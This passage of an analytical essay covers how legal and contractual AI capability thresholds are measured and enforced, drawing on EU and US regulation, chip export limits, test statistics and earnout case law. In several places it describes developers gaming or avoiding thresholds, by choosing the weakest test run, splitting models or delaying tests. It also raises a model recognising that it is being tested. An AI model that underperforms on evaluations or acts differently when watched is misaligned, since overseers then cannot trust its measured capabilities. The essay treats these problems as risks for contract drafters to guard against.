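AI developers could argue that their burden should be lighter than ByteDance's. The Digital Markets Act lets the Commission reject a company's arguments without a full investigation if they do not "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The AI Act's rebuttal provision does not use the word "manifestly" and requires "sufficiently substantiated" arguments, but the Commission applies the "manifestly" test in its AI guidelines. A developer with good but contestable evidence could claim that the Commission has made the test harder than the legislature did. The Commission would reply that both laws use the word "exceptionally".

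In September 2025, Meta and TikTok successfully challenged the way the Commission had adopted its method of counting users. The Commission charges very large platforms a yearly supervision fee based partly on their user numbers, and it had set out the method in the decisions imposing the fees. The General Court annulled those decisions because the method was an essential part of the calculation and the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act. The court did not find the method itself unreasonable, and it kept the fees in effect for up to a year so that the Commission could adopt a method properly.

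Zalando lost its challenge even though the same delegated act was missing, because its designation rested on the statute's own definition and the company's figures. This difference matters for AI because the Commission put its compute rules in guidelines, which it describes as non-binding, although the AI Act empowers it to set methods for documenting compute through delegated acts. If the Commission fined a developer whose model exceeded 10²⁵ operations only because the count included compute used to generate discarded synthetic data, the developer could cite the Meta and TikTok judgments and argue that the counting rule required a delegated act. The Commission would probably answer that the Act's preamble already mentions synthetic data, so the guidelines only explain the law. It would have more trouble defending the one-third rule for modified models with that argument, since the fraction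 comes from the guidelines.

### Numbers set by American agencies

The legislatures of California and New York wrote their compute limits into law, so there is no agency decision to challenge. When a federal agency chooses a number, companies can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside "arbitrary" rules. The agency has to explain how its evidence supports the rule, but judges give it considerable latitude over exactly where to draw a line. In *WJG Telephone v. FCC* (1982), the federal appeals court in Washington warned agencies not to pick numbers out of thin air. In *ExxonMobil v. FERC* (2002), it said it would generally leave a line in place unless it was "patently unreasonable". An agency that set a limit of 10²⁶ operations would therefore have to show why compute is a sensible measure and why the line belongs in roughly that region, but it would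 not have to prove that 9 × 10²⁵ was safe.

*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) made the source of an agency's power to set a threshold more important. For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to find the best reading themselves, though they may still give weight to an agency's expertise. Where Congress has given an agency discretion, judges must respect that choice and check that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and reasoned properly.

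Suppose Congress required a licence for "frontier models" and told an agency to set the compute limit. A court would ask whether the agency's choice of 10²⁶ operations was reasonable. If Congress had instead used the term without giving anyone the power to define it, the court would decide what "frontier model" meant and would treat the agency's number only as an informed opinion.

Congress moved proteins into a separate system of drug approval, and the Food and Drug Administration defined a protein as a chain of more than 40 amino acids with a specific, defined sequence. Teva argued that Copaxone, the multiple sclerosis drug whose patent had failed over its molecular weight, was a protein. In 2020 a federal court upheld the agency's refusal to classify it as one, relying on the old rule of deference to agencies. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *Loper Bright*, cited the case as one that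 raised a question judges are poorly equipped to answer.

### Chips built to fit the rules

Export controls on AI chips are a special case because Congress exempted them from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. A chip maker that objects to a limit is therefore unlikely to overturn it in court, but it can redesign the chip to comply with it.

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence to export chips to China if they reached two limits at once. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. (The EU, by contrast, counts every training operation equally, whatever its number of bits.) The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for the connections that let chips exchange data. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. Nvidia then made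 the A800 for China, with the same processing performance but slower connections, and later took the same approach with the more powerful H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3.

In October 2023 the department dropped connection speed from the test, so a processing performance of 4,800 was enough on its own to require a licence. It also limited performance density (performance divided by chip area) to stop companies replacing one large chip with several small powerful ones. Nvidia responded by designing the H20 chip to comply with the new limits.

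| Chip | Connection speed (GB per second) | Processing performance | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | Below | Licence needed |
| H800 | 400 | about 15,800 | Below | Licence needed |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | Below | Below |

The H20's performance was 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a stricter density limit would have applied. Its density was about 2.9 (2,368 ÷ 814 square millimetres), below the limit of 3.2 for chips of its performance. The department had measured what mattered most for training large models, and the H20 was much slower than the H800 at training. But Nvidia had improved the chip's memory speed, which the department had not measured. The fast memory made the H20 good at inference, which was becoming more important as developers gave models more time to reason.

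Nvidia had designed the H20 around a test that did not cover memory speed. In April 2025 the government told the company that this chip would need a licence too, because of its memory and connection speeds. It began granting licences that summer. Until January 2026 the department presumed that it would refuse licences to export such chips to China. It then began reviewing applications case by case for chips with processing performance below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualified for case-by-case review, with processing performance of about 15,800 and memory speed of about 4,800 gigabytes per second.

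## Measurement error and the burden of proof

Once regulators settle what to include, they can count a model's training operations fairly exactly. A test score is less certain because it is an estimate from a sample of tasks. Suppose a contract sets a threshold at 50 percent on a test, and a model passes 108 of 200 tasks, or 54 percent. On another 200 similar tasks, it might have passed 99 and fallen short. The drafters therefore need both a number and a decision rule that states how strong the evidence of a crossing must be. Jackson and colleagues compare the cyber thresholds of eight AI companies, and none of the definitions they quote includes such a rule.

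The standard error measures how far the score is likely to be from the model's true pass rate because of which tasks happened to be sampled. For a score p on n independent tasks, it is √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n). Here that is √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the score, from about 47 to 61 percent. If testers repeated the test many times with new tasks and calculated an interval this way each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

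### Four decision rules

The same score can meet the threshold or miss it, depending on the rule.

| Decision rule | 54 percent of 200 tasks | 45 percent of 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The observed score is over 50 percent | Met | Not met |
| The true rate is more likely than not over 50 percent | Met (87 percent probability) | Not met (8 percent probability) |
| The test shows with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is over 50 percent | Not met | Not met |
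| The test cannot rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a true rate over 50 percent | Met | Met |

Anyone can apply the observed-score rule without a statistician, but a model whose true rate is exactly 50 percent passes or fails more or less by chance. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) describes the same problem in factories, where approval of a process right at the limit is "effectively random". This may not matter much in a pricing clause, since a model at 49 percent is worth nearly as much as one at 51.

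The more-likely-than-not rule requires a starting assumption about the model's true rate. The 87 percent figure comes from a flat prior, which treats every possible true rate as equally plausible before the test. If an arbitrator instead expected, based on earlier models, a rate of about 45 percent, give or take 3.5 points, that expectation would carry as much weight as the test. The best estimate would then be 49.5 percent, and the probability that the model is over the threshold would drop to about 42 percent. Drafters who choose this rule should write the starting assumption into the contract.

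Under the 95 percent confidence rule, the lower limit is 54 − 1.645 × 3.5, or about 48 percent, so the model has not met the threshold. For a score of 54 percent to be enough, the test would need about 420 tasks, or (1.645 ÷ 0.04)² × 0.54 × 0.46. That calculation is one-sided, meaning it allows for error in only one direction. A two-sided calculation uses 1.96 instead of 1.645 and requires about 600 tasks. David Kaye and Hal Stern (2025), in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter of a manual for American judges, accept either approach if the expert discloses the choice. A contract that requires "95 percent confidence" is ambiguous unless it specifies which approach to use.

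The cannot-rule-out rule is far easier to trigger. With 200 tasks, the upper limit for a score of 45 percent is just under 51 percent, and a model has to score 44 percent or less to avoid triggering the rule. OpenAI applied a rule of this kind to Astra in August, though it did not specify a percentage.

### What the 200 tasks stand for

All these calculations assume that the 200 tasks are a sample from a larger set. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. If a contract concerns only the 200 listed tasks, and the model passes or fails each one consistently, then its true score is 54 percent and the threshold is met. The 3.5-point error matters if the contract concerns work of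 that kind in general. "Scores 50 percent on test T" suggests the first reading, but a party that would lose under it will argue for the second.

The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, and many are not. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on school problems built from templates. Scores on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. With ten templates, ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true score only about half the time. The effect was weaker for programming tasks, but 40 tasks from two software projects gave only about as precise a score as 26 tasks chosen at random.

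To correct for this, statisticians multiply the squared standard error by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of tasks from each source and ρ measures how similar results from the same source are. If the 200 tasks come from 20 projects, ten from each, and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The standard error rises from 3.5 to 4.9 points, and the probability that the model is above the threshold falls from 87 to about 80 percent. The test would then need about 800 tasks, rather than 420, to satisfy the 95 percent confidence rule. A contract should fix the number of sources as well as the number of tasks.

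Small specialised tests need particular care. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found that the usual formulas make error bars much too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. The formulas are least reliable when a model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. If a model produces no working attacks in 200 attempts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the tester were certain that the model could never produce one. Yet a model that succeeds 1.5 percent of the time would still fail all 200 attempts in about one test in 20.

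### Repeated testing

Now suppose the model's true rate is 45 percent, so it should not meet the threshold. It will still score at least 50 percent in about 9 percent of 200-task runs. If a supplier can test ten times and submit its best score, the chance that at least one run meets the threshold is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 60 percent. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold can instead submit its lowest score. A model with a true rate of 55 percent will score under 50 percent at least once in ten runs about half the time.

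These figures assume that the model stays the same and that every run uses a fresh, independent set of tasks. If the tester reuses the same 200 tasks, the results will usually vary less, because the same hard tasks come up each time. If the developer changes the prompts between runs, the runs no longer measure quite the same thing.

The drafters should specify who can demand a retest, how soon and on which tasks, and which result counts. They should also require the developer to disclose every run, including the ones it abandoned. The simplest way to handle repeated runs is to combine their results. Over ten runs totaling 2,000 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 45 percent would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching 50 percent overall. Combining results works badly if the developer keeps improving the model, because the early runs then lower the average. *Adaptive auditing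 of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) belongs to a line of work on tests whose error rates hold even if the auditor keeps checking the results and stops whenever they look clear.

If a safety threshold uses a model's best score across ten settings, that score is partly luck. The tester can remove most of the luck by rerunning the best setting on new tasks and counting only the new score.

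### How much proof to require

The right level of proof depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Acting on a crossing that has not happened is a false alarm, which costs C_false and has probability 1 − p. Failing to act on a real crossing costs C_missed and has probability p. Acting is the cheaper choice on average when p × C_missed is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

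Act when p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_missed)

If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of a crossing exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 percent. This can justify a precautionary rule for safeguards, because an unnecessary safeguard costs some money and causes some delay, while a missing one might let criminals into a hospital's network. On 200 tasks with a flat prior, a score of about 45.5 percent is enough to put the probability above 10 percent.

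A clause that ends a licence may need a higher standard of proof than one that requires safeguards. If the licence ends wrongly, the customer may have to abandon products built on the model. If it wrongly continues, the licensor might only have to wait a few months for the next test. Suppose ending it wrongly does nine times as much harm. The licence should then end only when the probability exceeds 90 percent, so a score of 54 percent, which gives a probability of 87 percent, would not end it. The same test result can therefore require safeguards and leave a licence in force.

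Licence fees should not count in this calculation if they only move from one company to the other, because the loss and the gain cancel out. Only losses that nobody recovers, such as the abandoned products, justify departing from 50 percent. The parties can estimate those losses more honestly at signing than after a test, when each knows which answer would favour it.

In safety, the rule can require more evidence than anyone can collect. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) derives an equivalent rule for tests in which a model produces no harmful output. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the tester starts from even odds. To distinguish a model that causes harm once in 100 prompts from one that does so half as often, the tester needs 915 prompts with no harmful output. If the first model instead causes harm once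 in 10,000 prompts, and the second still half as often, the tester needs about 92,000. A developer that must rule out rare catastrophes will therefore often have to act regardless of its test results, or rely on other evidence.

### Why 95 percent confidence is not a standard of proof

Civil courts usually ask whether a fact is more likely than not. A p-value is the probability of getting results at least as strong as those observed if there were no real effect, which is different from the probability that there is no effect. Lawyers are tempted to treat a confidence level as the probability that a claim is true. In *Giles v. Wyeth* (2007), a plaintiff whose study had a p-value of 0.15 argued that this represented "85% certainty" and easily satisfied the civil standard. Kaye and Stern list her argument among examples of a common error.

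In the worked example, a model with a true rate of 50 percent would pass at least 108 of 200 tasks about 14 percent of the time, so a lawyer might wrongly claim 86 percent certainty that the model is over the threshold. The error is hard to see because a flat prior happens to give nearly the same figure, 87 percent. But the arbitrator who expected a rate of about 45 percent gets a probability of 42 percent from the same data.

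The opposite mistake is to insist on 95 percent confidence because scientists do. Neil Cohen, a professor, imagined a company suing for the price of a computer chip that never reached the buyer. The company had to prove that the chip had worked, and its only evidence was that 51 of 100 other chips from the same batch worked. Cohen thought it should lose, because the lower confidence limit for the share of working chips was about 43 percent. Kaye (1987) replied in *Apples and Oranges* that Cohen had confused the reliability of a method with the probability of a fact. On Kaye's account, the civil standard treats a wrong verdict for either side as equally serious. The cost rule then puts the line at 50 percent, so a court that demanded 95 percent confidence would apply a much stricter standard.

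The parties can still write 95 percent confidence into their contract. For example, they could agree that a model meets the threshold if, on a test of at least 420 independent tasks, the one-sided 95 percent lower confidence limit on its success rate is above 50 percent. A judge would then decide, on the ordinary civil standard of proof, whether the tester followed the procedure and got that result, without anyone having to calculate the probability that the model "really" had the capability.

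### Who bears the burden and who holds the evidence

The 95 percent confidence rule puts the burden of proof on the side that says the model has crossed the threshold, while the cannot-rule-out rule puts it on the side that says the model hasn't. On a 200-task test, whichever side has the burden loses if the model scores between about 44 and 56 percent.

The burden of proof also affects how much testing people want to do. If an outsider must prove that a model crossed the threshold, a developer that wants to avoid that finding benefits from a small, inconclusive test. If the developer must rule out a crossing, a small test hurts it, because with only 20 tasks its model could pass at most six, which is 30 percent rather than 44. The case for putting the burden on the developer in safety rules is strong, because the developer holds the model and can pay for more tasks. In merger cases the burden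 falls on the buyer who invokes a material adverse change, but that buyer can at least read the target's audited accounts.

Courts can also raise a party's burden of proof when it has destroyed evidence. Laster (2026), in *In re World Wrestling Entertainment, Inc. Merger Litigation*, considered executives who set messages on the Signal app to delete themselves, sometimes within an hour, although company lawyers had told them to preserve evidence. The judge presumed certain facts against two of them, which they can rebut at trial only with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than more likely than not. He explained that the shareholders suing them could not use the deleted messages. A developer that destroyed its test records during a dispute could face similar treatment in Delaware.

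English courts are less formulaic. According to 11KBW's *burden of proof and adverse inferences*, the Supreme Court held in *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021) that how much a witness's absence matters depends on context and common sense, not legal rules.

It is harder to penalise a developer for failing to create evidence. Kaye argues that a court may hold weak statistical evidence against a party that could easily have produced something better, so a developer that stopped at 200 tasks when it could easily have run 400 more might have to explain why. A contract can settle the matter in advance by requiring a minimum test, making the developer keep full records, and treating a refusal to give access as proof of what the other side alleges.

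### Errors that more tasks do not cure

Kaye and Stern stress that a larger sample reduces random error but does not protect against bias. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI tests in which evaluators explain which sources of uncertainty they considered, including sampling, elicitation and the grader.

Testers increasingly use AI models to grade answers, and these graders make mistakes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) calls statistical tests on uncorrected AI grades "the most dangerous" of the poor practices it reviews. Suppose a grader passes 15 percent of failed attempts and fails 5 percent of successful ones. A model with a true success rate of just under 49 percent will then score 54 percent (0.4875 × 0.95 + 0.5125 × 0.15). With a million tasks, the confidence interval around 54 percent would be tiny, but the conclusion would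 still be wrong. To fix this, testers can have people check a random sample of the grades, then correct the score for the errors they find.

Weak elicitation usually makes scores too low. If poor prompts reduce a model's pass rate from 55 to 45 percent, testing it on more tasks will only make the 45 percent estimate more precise.

Kaur recommends checking the test method on a model already known to have the capability. Suppose a team of testers can draw dangerous behaviour out of 90 percent of unsafe models, but also out of 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the team starts from even odds and finds nothing, the probability that the model is unsafe falls to 10 percent. If the team could instead draw dangerous behaviour out of 85 percent of acceptable models, finding nothing would lower the probability only to 40 percent. A team that sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer,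 has run only one trial. The check on the known model can mislead if the new model recognises that it is being tested and the known model did not, because the testers will then overestimate their chance of finding the capability.

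## Earnout litigation: avoided, manipulated and outdated milestones

A test can only measure a model that the developer has built and submitted, so a developer with money at stake may prefer not to finish the model, or to finish it on a different date. Courts have seen this problem in disputes over earnouts, the part of a company's sale price that depends on later milestones. After the sale, the buyer usually runs the company and decides how much to spend on a product and when to launch it, and those decisions can affect whether the sellers are paid.

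A capability trigger can leave one side just as dependent on the other. If a developer owes a partner $50 million once its model passes a test, the developer has a reason to delay passing, and it controls the training, the testing and the release date. Sometimes the developer instead benefits from meeting the trigger sooner, which is why Microsoft had to worry that OpenAI would declare AGI early.

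Earnouts are common, and sellers usually get much less than the maximum. SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026) reports them in 24 percent of 2025 purchases of private companies outside the life sciences, up from 17 percent between 2014 and 2022. The figure was 78 percent for drug and biotechnology companies. In a sample of 100 earnout deals that closed between 2021 and mid-2024, sellers had received some money in 59, but only 21 percent of the maximum total.

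These figures do not show that buyers cheat. Parties often agree on an earnout because the seller is more optimistic than the buyer, and the buyer may have been right. Disputes are harder to count because many end in private settlements. The consultancy BRG expects the value of merger disputes to rise faster than their number, partly because earnouts increase the risk of conflict (*M&A Disputes Report 2026*, 2026).

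### Conduct meant to avoid payment

The defence contractor Qinetiq bought a cybersecurity company, Cyveillance, for $40 million and promised up to $40 million more if Cyveillance's revenue reached a set level. Qinetiq agreed not to divert or defer revenue "with the intent of reducing or limiting" the earnout. Revenue fell short, and the sellers received no earnout. They argued that Qinetiq had made business decisions it knew would reduce revenue. In *Lazard v. Qinetiq* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the sellers had to prove that a wish to avoid the payment at least partly motivated those decisions, not just that Qinetiq knew their effect. The sellers had not proved this.

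The sellers also lost their claim under the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which is part of every Delaware contract. During the negotiations they had asked for broader promises about how Qinetiq would run the business, and Qinetiq had refused. The court would not use the implied covenant to add those promises to the contract.

The duty is more useful against a buyer that actively moves results elsewhere. In *American Capital v. LPL* (2014), the sellers of Concord alleged that LPL, the buyer, had failed to adapt its technology to support Concord's services and had shifted Concord's revenue to another subsidiary to avoid the earnout. The Court of Chancery dismissed the first claim because the sellers could have foreseen the problem and negotiated a promise about it. It allowed the second to proceed because the parties would surely have forbidden such a shift if they had discussed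 it. The ruling was preliminary, so the court did not decide whether the allegations were true.

A related rule, the prevention doctrine, stops a party from relying on the failure of a condition if its own breach materially contributed to that failure. In *Snow Phipps*, the buyers of the cake-decoration company DecoPac argued that they did not have to close the deal because their loans had not come through. The judge found that they had not made the promised efforts to get the loans, applied the doctrine, and ordered them to close. The doctrine requires a breach, so it does not apply to a buyer that merely uses a freedom the contract gave it.

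English law offers less help, partly because it has no general duty of good faith in commercial contracts. In *King Crude Carriers v Ridgebury* (2025), the UK Supreme Court also refused to treat a condition as fulfilled just because one party had wrongly prevented it. The other party must instead claim damages and prove its loss.

### Late releases, split models and early declarations

Suppose a developer must pay an early investor $50 million if, by 31 December, it releases a model that scores at least 70 percent on a named test. In November its new model scores 74 percent in private, and the developer schedules the release for January.

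If the contract used Qinetiq's wording, the investor would need evidence of motive. A message such as "let's wait until the payment lapses" would probably be enough, even if the developer also wanted time for safety testing. Without such a message, the investor would find the safety explanation hard to disprove. If the contract did not restrict the release date at all, a Delaware judge would ask why an investor who cared about timing had not negotiated a restriction. The parties could tie the payment to the private score instead of the release, but then the developer would have a reason to postpone the test.

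The developer could also split the model in two. Suppose half of the test covers coding and half covers science. One new model scores 90 percent on coding and 40 percent on science, and another does the reverse. Each averages 65 percent, so neither reaches the threshold, but a customer who sends every question to the right model gets 90 percent. The investor could compare this to LPL's alleged shifting of revenue. The developer would answer that specialised models are often cheaper to run, and that the investor could have foreseen them. The two sides would be arguing about purpose, as with chips designed just below an export limit, except that a contract can define the "system" as all the models a developer offers together.

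An early declaration raises a different issue, because nobody has prevented the condition from occurring. If a licence ends when the developer "determines" that its system has reached a given level, the licensee would have to challenge the determination itself. *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026) restated the rule that the implied duty can limit a party's discretion over a central part of a contract, and may require the party to use it reasonably and in good faith. A declaration made a week before a large payment, using a test that the developer's own staff distrusted, might fail this standard, while a careful declaration that turned out to be wrong would probably meet it.

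### How hard a party must try

A buyer can unintentionally miss a milestone by giving the product too little money or attention, so sellers often ask it to promise "commercially reasonable efforts". The parties can define these by the buyer's own usual practice (an inward-looking definition) or by what similar companies would do (an outward-looking one).

The largest recent case used an inward-looking definition of the buyer's required efforts. In 2019 Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion in cash, according to Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*. It agreed to pay up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached regulatory and sales milestones. It also promised to make the same efforts it usually made for its own "priority medical device products" of similar potential at a similar stage. Johnson & Johnson then made Auris's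 main robot, iPlatform, compete against a robot from its own programme, and later combined the two projects. The robots reached none of the milestones, according to Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026).

In 2024 Vice Chancellor Lori Will awarded Auris's former shareholders more than $1 billion, finding that Johnson & Johnson had broken its promise and committed fraud during the negotiations. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of her decision in January 2026. Justice LeGrow held that the word "priority" barred Johnson & Johnson from neglecting the milestones because of profitability, competition or other business concerns.

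In *Himawan v. Cephalon*, the buyer won under an outward-looking definition of effort. Cephalon had bought a company that was developing an antibody, and would owe the sellers $200 million if regulators approved the drug for a disease of the oesophagus. The contract required Cephalon to make the effort that a company with similar resources and expertise would make. After discouraging trial results, Cephalon and its new owner, Teva, stopped developing the drug for that disease. In 2024 the Court of Chancery found that a similar company could reasonably have stopped as well, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed.

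An outward-looking definition can also favour the seller. In 2018 the drug company Alexion bought Syntimmune for $400 million, plus up to $800 million in milestone payments, and promised to put as much effort into Syntimmune's drug as similar companies typically would. AstraZeneca bought Alexion three years later, and Alexion then dropped the drug. In *SRS v. Alexion* (2024), the Court of Chancery found that Alexion had broken its promise. The search for savings after the merger had strongly influenced the decision, and a typical company without that merger would not have had the same reason to stop.

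Either definition could cause problems in an AI contract. Few companies have the computing power of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so an outward-looking test might leave experts arguing about two or three rivals whose internal plans are secret. An inward-looking test requires the developer's own records, and it favors a developer with low standards unless the drafters choose a demanding comparison, as Auris's sellers did.

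Inward-looking wording could work well for elicitation. A developer that wants impressive scores for a product launch has good reason to bring out its model's best performance. A contract or safety framework could require the developer to try at least as hard when it tests for a capability it would rather not find. An outsider could compare the prompts, tools and computing budgets used in the two sets of tests without deciding how much effort is reasonable in general.

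### Technical terms in a milestone

Even experts who negotiate a contract together can leave a technical term unclear. Gilead bought Calistoga, a company with a promising cancer drug, and agreed to pay $50 million if regulators approved the drug as a first treatment for a "Hematologic Cancer Indication" (hematologic cancers affect the blood). European regulators then approved it as a first treatment only for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia patients who had certain genetic changes and could not take the usual therapy.

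In *SRS v. Gilead* (2017), the sellers argued that any approved use of a drug was an "indication". Gilead replied that the word meant the disease, so approval for a small group of patients was not enough. The Delaware Court of Chancery found both meanings possible and concluded from the negotiations that the parties had meant approval for a disease. Gilead therefore did not have to pay the milestone payment, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed.

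The words "scientific field" in an AI contract could cause the same dispute. If a payment falls due when a system reaches "expert level in a scientific field", a developer might claim it for a system that is excellent at predicting how proteins fold but ordinary at the rest of biology, because people who work on protein folding consider it a field. The contract price might help a court interpret the term, since few customers would pay the same for one speciality as for all of biology.

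Alexion also disagreed with Syntimmune's sellers about whether an early clinical trial had met the definition of the first milestone. The court found that it had, so Alexion owed the full $130 million. Alexion had stopped pursuing the later milestones, so the court had to estimate what would have happened if the company had kept its promise. In 2025 the court awarded about $181 million for those milestones rather than the full $670 million, because the drug might have failed anyway.

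The distinction matters to anyone claiming that a developer avoided a threshold. Suppose a $100 million payment depends on a model passing a test, and the developer wrongly abandons the model. If the model had a 30 percent chance of passing, the claim is worth about $30 million. If the model was tested instead, and the parties disagree only about whether its result meets the definition of a pass, the claim is worth the full $100 million or nothing.

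### When the named test disappears

The contract for Auris made its regulatory payments depend on 510(k) clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For iPlatform's first use in general surgery, the FDA then required "de novo" review instead, which is for new kinds of device with no suitable equivalent.

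Johnson & Johnson could no longer reach the first milestone as written. In 2024 Will used the implied duty to fill the gap. She reasoned that the parties had not anticipated the change, and would have agreed to replace the old route with the new one if they had. Johnson & Johnson therefore had to make the promised efforts to get de novo approval. About $300 million of the award came from this milestone, according to Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*.

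The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that part of the decision. LeGrow pointed out that the contract repeatedly named 510(k) clearance and placed the risk of FDA "developments" on the sellers. The FDA had also signalled publicly that its policy was changing. The implied duty covers only events the parties could not have anticipated, which excludes unlikely events they could have anticipated but failed to consider.

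Johnson & Johnson still had to pursue the other regulatory milestones, even though this meant taking the robot through de novo review first. LeGrow found that the change of route had not materially affected the time or cost of getting the robot cleared. That finding makes the loss of the first payment look harsh. If the new route cost about the same and led to the same market, the parties probably cared little which one the robot took. 510(k) clearance was a proxy for permission to sell the robot, and the court enforced it even though the robot could now reach the market another way. The best defence of the ruling is that billion-dollar companies can write "or any replacement" into the contract themselves, and a judge who adds those words later may remove a risk that one side accepted in return for a better price.

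A benchmark can disappear in much the same way. Suppose a supplier earns a $20 million bonus if its model scores 90 percent on a named test within five years, and the publisher withdraws the test in the third year. The supplier asks a Delaware court to use the publisher's new test instead. It would probably lose, because anyone in the industry can foresee that benchmarks expire. The customer would keep its $20 million even if the model had become far better than either side expected.

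The supplier has one argument that Auris's sellers lacked, because anyone with a copy of an old test can still run it, whereas only the FDA can grant 510(k) clearance. Unless the contract requires a score from the publisher, the supplier could hire an independent tester and claim the bonus under the contract's original wording. This would not work if the publisher had kept the questions secret, as ARC Prize does with some of its games, and it would be unconvincing if the publisher had withdrawn the test because the answers had leaked.

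*Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026) relays advice that the law firm Fried Frank gave within weeks of the decision: consider that a regulator might eliminate, replace or modify the approval named in the contract, even if that seems unlikely. The same could easily happen to a benchmark named in an AI capability threshold.

### Who controls the business in the meantime

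Sellers can also ask to keep running the business until the earnout period ends. The founders of Unknown Worlds, which makes the game *Subnautica*, did this when they sold the studio to the publisher Krafton in 2021. Krafton paid $500 million and promised up to $250 million more. It had to pay $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, measured over the studio's best four consecutive quarters (Will, 2026, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*).

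The earnout would therefore reach its maximum at about $150 million of revenue (69.8 + 250 ÷ 3.12). Below that point, each dollar of sales delayed past the deadline would save Krafton more than three dollars. To protect themselves, the two founders and the studio's president, Ted Gill, obtained "operational control", including over launches, for as long as any of them worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for specified serious misconduct.

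In May 2025 Krafton's staff forecast that releasing *Subnautica 2* that August would lead to an earnout of about $192 million. The game would go on sale in "early access", meaning players could buy an unfinished version and suggest improvements. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover", and asked ChatGPT for help. The reply was that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". Krafton then locked the studio out of the platform where it sold its games and dismissed all three of its leaders. The only reason Krafton gave was their "intention to proceed with a premature release" (quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026).

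Krafton later dropped this explanation and argued that the founders had largely stopped working and that all three men had downloaded company data. Will found that Krafton had long known about the founders' reduced roles, and that the men had downloaded the data to protect the studio's work. She called the new justifications pretexts. Internal messages made Krafton's motive much easier to prove than Qinetiq's. In one, sent during the dispute, a Krafton employee wrote that people seemed to be looking for excuses not to pay.

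But the sellers could win without proving that motive, because Krafton had promised to leave control with the three leaders and then took it away without a valid reason under the contract. Kamkar, in *Delaware Courts Sharpen Focus on Earn-Outs*, contrasts this express right with the implied duty at issue in the Auris case. Sellers with an express right avoid most of the argument about what the parties would have agreed to.

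In March 2026, Will ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill as chief executive, with authority over the launch, and to stop using the studio's board to obstruct him. She did not reinstate the founders, because reinstating Gill was enough to restore the control the sellers had negotiated. She also extended the earnout deadline by 258 days, the length of Gill's absence, to 15 September 2026. The sellers kept an option to extend it by another six months. Will left damages for a second phase of the case.

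The studio released the game on 15 May and sold more than four million copies in five days, according to 문 (2026), in *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*. On 1 July Krafton announced a settlement without disclosing its terms, and the sellers dropped the lawsuit. Holt (2026), in *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again*, reported that Gill was leaving again. GamesRadar+'s *Subnautica 2 devs win* reports that Krafton would pay the whole team "significantly more" in bonuses than it had planned. The parties settled before any court ruled on how much of the earnout Krafton owed.

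A company that depends on an AI milestone could ask for similar control over testing, but control over release is riskier. A partner owed $50 million on release has a reason to launch a model before its safeguards are ready. The contract could instead let the developer delay release for safety reasons but make the payment due once the model passes the test.

Extending the deadline would also work less well for AI than it did for a video game. Scores on tests such as ARC-AGI-3 can rise so fast that an extra 258 days could turn a difficult milestone into an easy one and give the injured party more than it lost. A fairer remedy might be to find out what the model could do on the original date. Developers usually save copies of a model during training, so an independent tester could run the copy from that date, provided the contract required the developer to keep it.

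## Who decides: boards, expert panels, arbitrators and courts

An independent tester can run a saved model and report its score, but someone has to decide whether the score ends a licence or makes a payment due. A contract can leave that decision to one party's board, an expert or panel of experts, arbitrators, or a court. Arbitrators are private judges who hear both sides and can decide a whole dispute, while an expert answers one defined question, largely from their own knowledge.

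| Decider | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Access to evidence | Main grounds of challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
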